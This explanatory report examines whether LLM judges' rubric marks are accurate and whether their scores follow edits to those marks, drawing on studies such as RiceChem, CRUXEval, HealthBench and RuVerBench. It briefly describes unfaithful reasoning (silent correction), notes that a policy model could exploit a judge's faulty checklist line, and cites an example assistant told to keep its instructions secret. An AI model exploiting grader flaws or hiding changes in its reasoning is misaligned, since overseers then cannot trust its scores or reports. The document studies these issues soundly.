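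$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^*) = \hat y_i^*\right]$$

$F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of answers that match the model's own list, and $F_{\text{OOD}}$ is the share that match the edited list. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ counts only the examples that pass both checks.

One RiceChem question asks why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. For one student's answer, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one true mark to false, the model gave a 6, matching the new count. For another student's answer, the model marked four items true but gave a 6. The correct list had two true items, and when the researchers supplied that list, the model gave a 2.

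The original list in the second case supported a grade of 4, not the 6 that Somov and colleagues report when they present the case as a successful correction. The case therefore passes $F_{\text{OOD}}$ but fails $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$, although the model did what the edit required.

### The chemistry grades

The last column of this table multiplies $F_{\text{ID}}$ by $F_{\text{OOD}}$, which gives the value $F_{\text{Strong}}$ would have if failures before and after the edit were independent.

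| Model | $F_{\text{ID}}$ | $F_{\text{OOD}}$ | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Falcon-3 3B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
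| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$, which averages about 18 percentage points on RiceChem. They take it as a sign that models appear consistent with their own lists but don't update their answers when someone edits the lists. They conclude that such lists are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

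However, some of this gap is built into the measures. An example counts towards $F_{\text{Strong}}$ only if it also counts towards $F_{\text{ID}}$, so $F_{\text{Strong}}$ can never exceed $F_{\text{ID}}$, and any failure after the edit can only lower $F_{\text{Strong}}$. Suppose a model always counts the marks it is given and gets the count right with probability $p$, whether or not the list has been edited. If its errors are independent, $F_{\text{ID}}$ is $p$, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is $p^2$, and the gap is $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, the gap is 25 points even though the model never ignores an edit.

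Qwen3-235B fits this description well. Its grades matched its own lists 83% of the time and the edited lists 83% of the time. If its counting errors were independent, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ would be 0.69, and the reported figure is 0.70.

Comparing $F_{\text{ID}}$ directly with $F_{\text{OOD}}$ avoids the built-in gap. Averaged over the 12 models, the match falls from 0.63 to 0.58, a drop of 6 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. Three models (Qwen-3 8B, Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B) matched the edited lists more often than their own.

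The models had little chance to count carefully because the researchers turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode and required the grade immediately after the list, with no working in between. GPT-4 had the same limitation when it miscounted its nine marks under the plain prompt described earlier.

Counting errors don't explain every row so easily. Qwen-3 4B's scores matched its own lists 92% of the time but the edited lists only 74%. It could clearly count most lists, so some of the original matches probably came from judging the student's answer directly rather than counting the marks. Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 1.7B also did much worse after the edits.

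Independence is also only an approximation. Llama-3.1 8B has an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of 0.27, far above the 0.10 expected under independence, so its failures must cluster in the same examples, perhaps because some lists are hard to count or some outputs are hard to parse. If Qwen3-235B's counting errors also cluster, it could have ignored a few edits despite the close match between 0.70 and 0.69.

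A placebo edit would help to distinguish a judge that ignores edits from one that miscounts. The auditor returns the judge's own list unchanged, asks for the score again and counts how often the score doesn't match the list. If 17% of scores don't match an unchanged list, the same rate after an edit is no evidence that the judge ignored it. The wrong scores themselves also help, because a judge that ignores an edit will tend to repeat its old score, whereas one that miscounts may write a different number. Editing several marks at once makes this difference clearer, because a single flip on RiceChem changes the correct grade by only one point, and a miscount could land on the old grade.

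### When the input already contains the answer

A better explanation for the results on CRUXEval is that the model ignores the edits. In one example from the paper, a Python function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records the intermediate value as 4, and the output is 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7, so the edited trace implies an output of 14. But the model can still see the code and the input, so it can work out 8 without the trace.

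Qwen3-235B matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited ones only 17%. For Qwen-3 32B, the rate fell from 66% to 27%. If Qwen3-235B's errors had been independent and stayed at the original rate, its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ would have been about 0.55, but it was 0.16. Llama-3.1 70B matched its own traces less often than Qwen3-235B did (60%), but it matched the edited ones far more often (47%). Somov and colleagues think that models that are better at code skip the trace and compute the output from the function.

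Fact-checking gives the models a similar shortcut, since they reached the right AVeriTeC verdict without writing a checklist 82% of the time on average. The average match between verdict and checklist fell from 0.70 before the edits to 0.55 after them. The instructions reproduced in the paper tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify how to combine the yes and no answers. The model has to infer the rule from a few worked examples, so some mismatches may come from misunderstanding it.

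The pattern is reversed on TabFact, where the models matched the edited queries more often than their own (0.48 versus 0.29 on average). The models had to write their own queries in an unfamiliar formal language, and the researchers' versions were probably cleaner.

RiceChem grades are harder to guess from the input. On average, models gave the right grade only 27% of the time without a checklist and 28% with one. A model that doesn't know the answer can't easily bypass the checklist, which may be why the larger models followed edits better here than on code. Most rubric judging falls between code and RiceChem. A judge can't read "9/12" off the dishwasher reply, but it can easily decide that the reply is decent and deserves about 0.75.

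### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Somov and colleagues found that on most tasks, and especially on RiceChem and TabFact, models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. A corrected mark agrees with the student's answer and a counterfactual one contradicts it, so if models resisted edits because the edits were false, they should have followed corrections more often.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the marks for oversight. A teacher usually overrules a mark because it is wrong, and these models followed that kind of edit less often.

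But the two kinds of edit used different examples. A counterfactual edit starts from a list the model got right, and a correction starts from one it got wrong, so corrections tend to involve harder answers. A correction can also change several marks at once, as in the silicon example, where two true marks became false. A cleaner comparison would use the same answer with the correct list in one run and a false list in another, and change the same number of marks each time.

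### A calculator, firmer instructions and training

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make answers follow the lists. In the first, the model passes its list to an external tool, which applies the rule and returns the answer. For RiceChem, the model writes a call such as "calculate_score" followed by the true and false marks, and the result becomes the grade. The answer now fails to follow an edited list only if the model passes the tool something that doesn't imply the same result as that list.

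The gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell below 3 points for most of the eight models and four tasks in this experiment. The exceptions on RiceChem were Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), two small models that had trouble copying the marks into a valid tool call. The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap without the tool. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, for example, that gap is 41 points in the main results and 63 in this experiment.

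The tool may work because the judge no longer has to count, because it can no longer write a grade from an overall impression, or both. The researchers stress the first explanation when they discuss the overall results and the second when they discuss code, where a compulsory tool call prevents grading from an impression. But average accuracy on the RiceChem grades rose only from 28% to 29%, because the tool doesn't correct the marks.

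The second approach was to warn the model. One prompt said that somebody might have altered the list and that the list should take priority over the original input. A stronger version called the list "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense. The results varied widely:

- On RiceChem, the milder warning raised Qwen3-235B's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ from 0.70 to 0.85, and the stronger one raised it to 0.86. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and then to 0.17.
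- On AVeriTeC, the stronger warning raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75.
- On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B stayed at about 0.15 under every prompt.

The milder warning also raised the share of Qwen3-235B's grades that were consistent with its own unedited lists, from 83% to 94%. The warning apparently made the model process lists more carefully in general, which again suggests that the original problem was counting errors.

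On AVeriTeC, the same model's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell to 0.01 under both warnings, and its accuracy fell to 4% under the first and zero under the second. Even a poor judge is unlikely to get every answer wrong when there are only two options, so the program probably failed to find a verdict in the model's output. This also casts doubt on the model's low AVeriTeC score under the standard prompt, where its accuracy was only 40%.

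The third approach was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response in each pair. The preferred response followed the edited list, and the other kept the original answer. On RiceChem, this raised $F_{\text{Strong}}$ from 0.52 to 0.73 for Qwen-3 8B, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1 8B.

On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its $F_{\text{ID}}$ from 0.72 to 0.93, but $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell from 0.31 to 0.29. An auditor who only compared verdicts with checklists would have seen a large improvement. But after training, the model followed fewer than a third of the edits in the examples where it had been consistent. Independent errors can't explain this, because they would give an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of about 0.93², or 0.86.

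### Editing a list of errors

Some judges report a list of errors instead of a rubric. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested three such judges, Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. (NLG stands for natural language generation.) Each judge read a story or summary and looked for errors of one kind, such as incoherence. For each error, it quoted the faulty passage, explained the problem and gave a severity from 1 to 5. It then rated the whole text on a five-step scale from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The stories came from the HANNA dataset, and the summaries came from SummEval and QAGS.

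The researchers edited the list of errors and had the judge rate the text again, with the text still in view. They changed the severity numbers, rewrote the explanations to sound milder or harsher, and added or removed errors. The judge had no formula for turning errors into a rating, so an edit implied which way the rating should move but not by how much. An unchanged rating might therefore mean that the judge didn't use the edited information, or that it did but the edit was too small to change the rating.

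Their most drastic edit added an error of severity 5 that covered the whole text, with the explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text on the selected aspect". This table gives the share of ratings that changed:

| Judge | HANNA (stories) | SummEval (summaries) | QAGS (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | 19% | 66% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22% | 71% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 50% | 24% |

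For every judge, more than half of the story ratings stayed the same. Some couldn't fall because the text was already rated "Unacceptable", the lowest rating. This probably affected Nemotron most. Making the listed errors two levels milder, in both number and wording, changed 93% of its story ratings, while making them two levels harsher changed only 26%.

A lack of room to fall can't fully explain the results for the other two judges. When the researchers made the existing errors two levels harsher, Qwen changed 75% of its story ratings and Gemma changed 55%. If most of those changes were downward, as expected, many of the stories that kept their ratings after the critical error was added had room to drop a level. The added error may have had little effect because it named no specific fault. Terentowicz and colleagues show that even when it lowered a high rating from Nemotron on QAGS, the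 new rating wasn't the lowest possible.

Removing errors also had a modest effect. In the case the paper plots, Nemotron rated the factual consistency of SummEval summaries for which it had listed two, three or four errors. Removing all but one of those errors changed only 32% to 37% of the ratings.

Removing errors lowered the rating instead of raising it in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for certain combinations of judge and criterion. In the plotted Nemotron case, making every error one level milder lowered about 10% of the top ratings, which recovered when the errors were made milder still. Some of these drops may be random variation, and a placebo edit would show how much.

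Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that judges respond more to the wording of an explanation than to its severity number. Their figures support this for edits that lowered severity but not for edits that raised it. When the researchers lowered severity by two levels, rewording changed more ratings than renumbering did in seven of the nine combinations of judge and dataset. When they raised it by two levels, renumbering changed more ratings in seven of the nine. With Gemma on QAGS, for instance, higher numbers changed 60% of the ratings and harsher wording only 23%.

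### How much a coarse scale can hide

Rounding can hide the effect of an edit, just as it can hide an addition error. For example, a reply that meets items A, B and C of the dishwasher rubric but runs over 200 words earns 10/12. If the auditor changes item C to not met, the score falls to 8/12. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, these scores become 4.33 and 3.67. Both round to 4, so a judge that followed the edit would appear to have ignored it.

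Suppose a judge's unrounded assessments are spread evenly between the steps of the scale, and an edit moves each of them by a fraction $d$ of a step. After rounding, a share $d$ of the ratings will change. The 32% to 37% of ratings that Terentowicz and colleagues found to change after removing errors could therefore come from a judge whose assessment always improved by about a third of a step. That improvement might still be too small for a summary that has lost most of its listed errors, but the judge would have responded to every edit, including the roughly two in three that left the rating unchanged.

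Rounding is a poor explanation for the critical-error result. An error that ruins the whole text should lower an "Excellent" summary by four steps, and rounding can only hide a change of less than one step. Rounding doesn't affect the RiceChem results either, because each mark there is worth a full point of the grade.

With an open model, an auditor can detect effects too small to change the printed rating by reading the probability the judge assigns to each rating. If the probability of "Good" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a mark is edited, the mark had an effect, even though the printed rating is still "Good".

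### When a judge is right to resist

An edited mark is often false. If the dishwasher reply states the correct cause and the auditor changes item A to not met, a judge that still writes 0.75 has scored the reply correctly. Likewise, in the CRUXEval example, a model that still answers 8 after the researchers alter the trace is right about what the function returns.

Developers usually want models to catch errors of this kind. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, put false steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the written reasoning of nine open models. They used maths, science and logic problems that every model could already solve, and had each model continue eight times from each altered point. In most settings, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts. They often wrote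 "Wait" soon after the planted text and then corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite a planted error.

Whether resistance is a fault in a judge depends on its instructions. If the judge is told to give an overall rating and treat the marks as notes, it may disregard a mark that conflicts with its assessment of the reply. If it is told to add up the marks, a score of 9/12 beside marks that total 4/12 is an error, even if the reply deserves 9/12. A teacher who reads the record will think the reply missed the cause and won't understand the score.

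The judge could avoid this by correcting the mark openly, for example by writing that item A should be "met" because the reply does name the cause, and then giving 9/12. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open reasoning models for something similar. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and checked whether the rest of the output either followed the argument or identified its flaw. A common failure was silent correction, in which the model changes position without identifying the flaw.

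By their definition, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, with the worst results in code and maths. This figure includes more than silent corrections. An output counts as faithful only if it is coherent and the planted argument changes the model's reasoning or its answer, so a model that openly rejected the argument and kept its original position would also fail. Han and colleagues report that incoherence was the more common reason for failure, so such rejections account for a smaller part of the total.

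An auditor learns more from correcting a wrong mark than from falsifying a right one. If the judge has wrongly marked item B as not met, the auditor can change the mark to met and see whether the score rises by 3/12. The corrected mark agrees with the reply, so the reply gives no grounds for ignoring it. The auditor can also hide the reply and supply only the marks and weights. A judge that writes 4/12 when the reply is hidden and 9/12 when it is visible can add the weights correctly, and must be taking the extra points from the reply.

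### Edits that test the wrong thing

The position of an edit can matter as much as its content. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied experiments in which researchers corrupt steps in a model's written reasoning and measure how much its accuracy falls. In standard maths problems, the reasoning usually ends with a line that states the answer. When Garcia removed only that line, a small Qwen model's sensitivity to corruption near the end fell by a factor of about 19. The earlier sensitivity came mostly from the model copying the stated answer.

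A rubric judge that writes "Subtotal: 9/12" between its marks and its final score would create the same problem. If the auditor changed item A but left the subtotal alone, the judge might copy 9/12, and the mark would appear to have no effect. The score might also follow a change to the subtotal alone, even if the judge ignored the marks. The RiceChem lists contain no subtotal, but TabFact queries always end in "=True" or "=False", so a model can copy a truth value without working through the query. Garcia recommends testing the model on the question alone, checking how the format presents the answer, and corrupting every position in turn.

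Many current judges are closed models, which are difficult to test this way. Han and colleagues note that the developers of these models often protect the reasoning with measures such as signature checks, which interfere with edits. When the researchers put the planted reasoning into a conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written. An auditor can still paste edited marks into a new prompt and ask a closed judge for a score, but this tests whether the judge follows someone else's marks.

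Somov and colleagues and Terentowicz and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Today's judges should have little trouble counting eight marks, so the counting errors that explain much of the RiceChem gap have probably become rare. But judges may still often fail to follow edited marks. On CRUXEval, the largest Qwen model was the most consistent with its own traces and the least likely to follow edited ones. A stronger judge is also better able to reach a score without its marks.

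## Checking each mark against the response

To measure mark accuracy, an auditor needs reference labels, which are verdicts on the same items that don't come from the judge.

### Where the reference labels come from

A judge's marks can be checked against experts' marks. HealthBench's developers did this by having physicians mark whether model responses met rubric items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, which has 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one response paired with one item. Most cases have marks from only two physicians, and the two often disagree.

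The other approach is to build the responses so that the right marks are known in advance. The 4.72% error rate that Zhu held fixed in simulations came from a test of this kind. Zhu wrote ten-item checklists for 15 science questions, with one sentence stating each item, and assembled 210 answers from random subsets of those sentences. A distractor on the same subtopic usually replaces each missing sentence. In an answer about refrigerators, for example, a sentence claiming that evaporation releases heat into the interior replaces the correct one about heat absorption.

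An item is met only if its sentence is in the answer, so the labels are unambiguous. But the test is less realistic, because met items appear word for word and the judge mostly has to find a sentence. Zhu expects a realistic rubric to produce more errors.

### Two kinds of error

Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench cases as met. A judge that marked everything as met, without reading anything, would therefore be 77% accurate. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving met and unmet items equal weight:

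$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = 1 - \frac{a + r}{2}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "met" and "not met" marks, $FP$ counts false accepts, and $FN$ counts false rejects. The false-accept rate $a$ is the share of unmet items that the judge marks as met, and the false-reject rate $r$ is the share of met items that it marks as not met. The judge that reads nothing has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

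Medical studies usually report macro-F1 instead. For "met" marks, F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, and for "not met" marks, $TN$ replaces $TP$. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses it because the score penalizes both kinds of error and depends less on how common each label is. The judge that reads nothing would get about 0.44 on HealthBench.

Neither measure shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge that accepts 20% of unmet items and one that rejects 20% of met items can both have a balanced accuracy of 90%, but on a rubric without fault items the first scores too high and the second too low. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the two error rates separately, for the whole test and for each checklist line.

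Zhu's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 85 of 1,800 marks wrong (4.72%), and almost all of these errors were absent items marked as met. It accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. For one answer about refrigerators, it marked an item about an expansion valve as met, although the answer never mentions a valve.

These figures cover the 180 answers with readable judge output. The other 30 came from three questions, and counting all their missing marks as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%. Even without them, the 95% interval is wide, from 2.6% to 6.9%, because answers to the same question share a checklist and the test has only 13 usable questions.

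### What wrong marks do to the score

If the judge wrongly accepts item B in the dishwasher rubric, the reply's score rises from 9/12 (0.75) to 12/12 (1.00). A false accept on the word limit would add only 2/12, and one on the correct cause would add 5/12, but mark accuracy gives all three errors the same weight.

For a rubric with equal weights and no fault items, the expected score of a response that truly meets a share $p$ of the items is

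$$E[\text{score}] = p(1-r) + (1-p)\,a$$

With Zhu's error rates and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.104, or about 0.55 instead of 0.50. A response that meets 20% of the items would get 0.28, and one that meets 90% would get 0.91. Leniency helps weak responses most because they have more unmet items that the judge can mistakenly accept, so the gap between these two responses shrinks from 0.70 to 0.63. Grading more responses doesn't remove this error, because it always goes in the same direction.

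On a fault item, a false accept lowers the score. In the dishwasher reply, one ordinary item (B) and one fault item (E) are truly not met. If Zhu's rates applied to both, the errors would nearly cancel over many such replies, and the expected score would be 0.74. Individual scores would be much less accurate than that average suggests. The judge would wrongly accept only B about 9% of the time, giving 1.00, and only E about 9% of the time, giving 0.42.

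With Zhu's measured 4.72% in place of the hypothetical 5% used earlier, ten independent marks would all be right $0.9528^{10}$, or about 62%, of the time. That estimate treats every item and every answer alike, which Zhu's results contradict:

- Almost all the errors were false accepts, so the risk depends on how many items are absent. At Zhu's rates, ten independent marks would all be right 99% of the time for an answer that meets every item, and 33% of the time for one that meets none.
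- Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. The judge saw each line at most 14 times, so it got more than a third of its marks on those five lines wrong, compared with about 3.5% on the rest.
- Errors also occurred together in the same answers. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, while independent errors at the same rates would have given 0.47.

With an average error rate of 4.72%, anywhere from 53% to about 95% of the 180 records could be entirely correct, because errors that occur together affect fewer answers. The share is 53% if each of the 85 errors fell in a different answer, and about 95% if the errors came in blocks of ten. A negative binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered counts, gives about 68% with Zhu's mean and variance.

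That is better than 62%, but the affected answers have larger errors in their scores. When errors recur on one checklist line, every response to that question is judged by the same faulty line, so a model in training could learn to exploit it. If the developer has labels, the fix takes little work, since rewriting five lines might remove up to 29% of this judge's errors.

### Reversing the response

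Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, also used constructed responses, but had a model write them. They took 500 HealthBench conversations and chose one rubric item for each. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet the item and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B marked both. The marks came out as intended in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs:

| Response written to meet the item | Response written to violate it | Pairs | Share |
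|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 | 37.7% |
| Met | Met | 107 | 21.7% |
| Not met | Not met | 112 | 22.7% |
| Not met | Met | 88 | 17.8% |

(The two middle rows add up to 44.4%, although the paper gives 39.6% as the share of pairs in which the mark stayed the same.)

A pair counts as a success only if both marks are right, so the judge's 37.7% success rate is lower than its accuracy on single responses. A judge that guessed at random would succeed on 25% of pairs, and one that was right 90% of the time on each response, with independent errors, would succeed on 81%. Qwen gave the intended mark to 59% of the first responses and 60% of the second. An error rate of around 40% on each is still very poor.

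Some of the errors may come from the responses. A judge that ignored the response would tend to give both members of a pair the same mark, but in 17.8% of pairs the marks were the wrong way round. The model ran at a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness. Mistral-7B may also have failed to write what it was asked for, especially for fault items, where "meeting" the item means making the mistake. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty. Both models are also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about judges in use today.

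A second test reversed the item and left the response unchanged. The mark changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for responses by Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Llama. In most of the failures, the judge marked both versions as not met, which can be correct. For example, a response that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "recommends ibuprofen" nor "advises against ibuprofen".

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's marks from the text of the item alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. They see this as a sign that the wording of a rubric influences the judge. However, even a perfect judge's marks would be partly predictable, because some items are harder to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which item was being marked explains 15.8% of the variance in the physicians' own marks.

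### Physicians as the standard

In HealthBench's original check, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks, about the same as the physicians had against each other. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Disagreement among experts limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose two physicians each mark 86% of items correctly and make independent errors. They will agree 76% of the time, and a flawless judge will agree with either of them only 86% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as one physician. If the judge shares the physicians' mistakes, it can reach the same agreement while marking fewer items correctly.

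Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in marks, and 81.8% was specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better test cases could therefore make the labels somewhat more consistent, but even missing context explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

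A newer check reduced the noise by settling disagreements. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians marked each item for one response per conversation, and a group centred on physician co-authors resolved the disagreements. This produced 997 final labels, against which they tested several current judges:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in a conversation's score |
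|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | −0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |

Every judge was stricter than the physicians' final labels, the opposite of what Zhu found with Haiku. Gemini's macro-F1 was only 0.004 below Qwen's, but Gemini lowered the average score almost three times as much.

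Hisada and colleagues point out that all their judges beat the 0.756 that the two physicians scored against each other. The judges had an advantage in that comparison, because they were scored against the settled labels and each physician was scored against the other. Against the settled labels, the first and second physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly better than the best judge, but their own marks had helped determine those labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids both problems by scoring each of three senior physicians against the other two, with a fourth to break ties.

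The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of judge. On 52 conversations that overlap with the original HealthBench check, judges working in English reached a macro-F1 of only 0.667 to 0.674 against the original physicians, who reached 0.728 against each other. Two judges with reported scores of 0.85 and 0.67 may therefore be equally good at marking if they were compared with different labels.

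Some errors are random. When Hisada and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B mark the same responses again on items whose text hadn't changed, 7.3% of the marks were different.

### Two benchmarks for marks

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on items about following instructions, such as keeping to a topic or a format. The researchers collected 20,685 items from existing benchmarks and filtered them for difficulty. Four models first marked each response's whole rubric in one call, and the researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed. The models then marked the remaining items one at a time, and the 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the rest, two other judges, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and decided. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed became the Hard set.

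On the Easy set, balanced accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama-3.1-8B to 90% for Qwen3-235B. On the Hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56%, GPT-5.1 got 72%, Gemini 3 Pro got 83% and o3 got 85%.

These error rates are for items that models had already disagreed on, so a judge will do better on an ordinary rubric. Two models decided the labels, and one of them was o3, which came first on the Hard set. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so a flawless judge might score only about 85%.

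Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people label all 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench. Of these, 1,615 are about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 are about the logs of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. A hired team and an internal group marked every item independently, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

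Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and averaged each one's balanced accuracy over four categories of item:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are close to human annotators here, even though the humans helped to set the labels. But Peng and colleagues removed items that were subjective, ambiguous or made up of several conditions, and many real rubrics contain such items. Even without them, if errors were independent and equally common on met and unmet items, a judge with 94.7% accuracy would get all the marks on a ten-item rubric right only 58% of the time, and a judge with 89.4% accuracy only 33% of the time.

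### One item at a time, and with reasons

Pan and colleagues used part of their benchmark to compare separate and batched marking, with and without written reasoning before the mark. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Marking | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Separate, without reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Batched, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
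| Batched, without reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Separate marking helped by 7 to 12 points and reasoning by 7 to 9. Judges also differed less when they used both. When GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same responses in batches without reasoning, the share of items they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate marking and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably exaggerates the advantage of separate marking. They kept only items on which the four models had disagreed when marking in batches, so at least one model's batched mark was wrong on each item. For the Easy set, they then treated the models' unanimous separate marks as correct.

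RuVerBench doesn't have this bias, and its results depend on the task. Batching made little consistent difference for research reports, but for coding logs, every tested judge lost accuracy when a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. The evidence for one coding item may be scattered over dozens of tool calls, and a judge with five items has to search the same log for all of them. Batching may not reduce accuracy much for a short dishwasher reply, although it could still let one impression affect several marks.

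More reasoning doesn't always help. Hisada and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B did better with its thinking mode off (0.851) than on (0.820 to 0.825). This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because the HealthBench prompt requires a short explanation with every mark, even when thinking is off. Looking briefly at the evidence may provide most of the benefit, and long deliberation gives the judge more chances to invent requirements.

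Some models mark well without writing anything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On HealthBench items, Jev agreed with most physicians 77% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On RiceChem, Jev reached 81% and the other three 76% to 79%. These accuracies are not corrected for chance. If about 77% of the HealthBench items in the sample were met, as in the full dataset, a judge that marked every item as met would also score about 77%.

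Another way to spend the money is to have the same judge mark each item several times and take the majority vote. In RuVerBench, this improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Voting removes random errors, like the 7.3% of marks that changed on a second run, but it can't fix an item that the judge gets wrong every time.

### Which items fail most

The hardest items for the judges in RubricEval concerned staying on topic, format, quality, completing the task and keeping to a role. Most of these leave room for interpretation. Format is an exception, and Pan and colleagues suggest checking it with rules instead of a model. A program can count words better than a judge, so item D in the dishwasher rubric doesn't need a language model.

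In RuVerBench, judges did worse on the facts and logic of research reports than on their format. On coding logs, they did worst on tool use and compliance with project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 86% on items about the requested task but 72% on items about tools.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two common patterns. In one, the judge marks an item as met when the response does only part of what it requires. In their example, an assistant has secret instructions not to reveal passwords or keys and not to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses by citing the rule. The item requires the assistant to keep its instructions hidden, but the judge marks it as met because the assistant protected the key. In the other pattern, the judge adds a requirement of its own, such as a particular wording, and rejects a response that meets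 the item as written.

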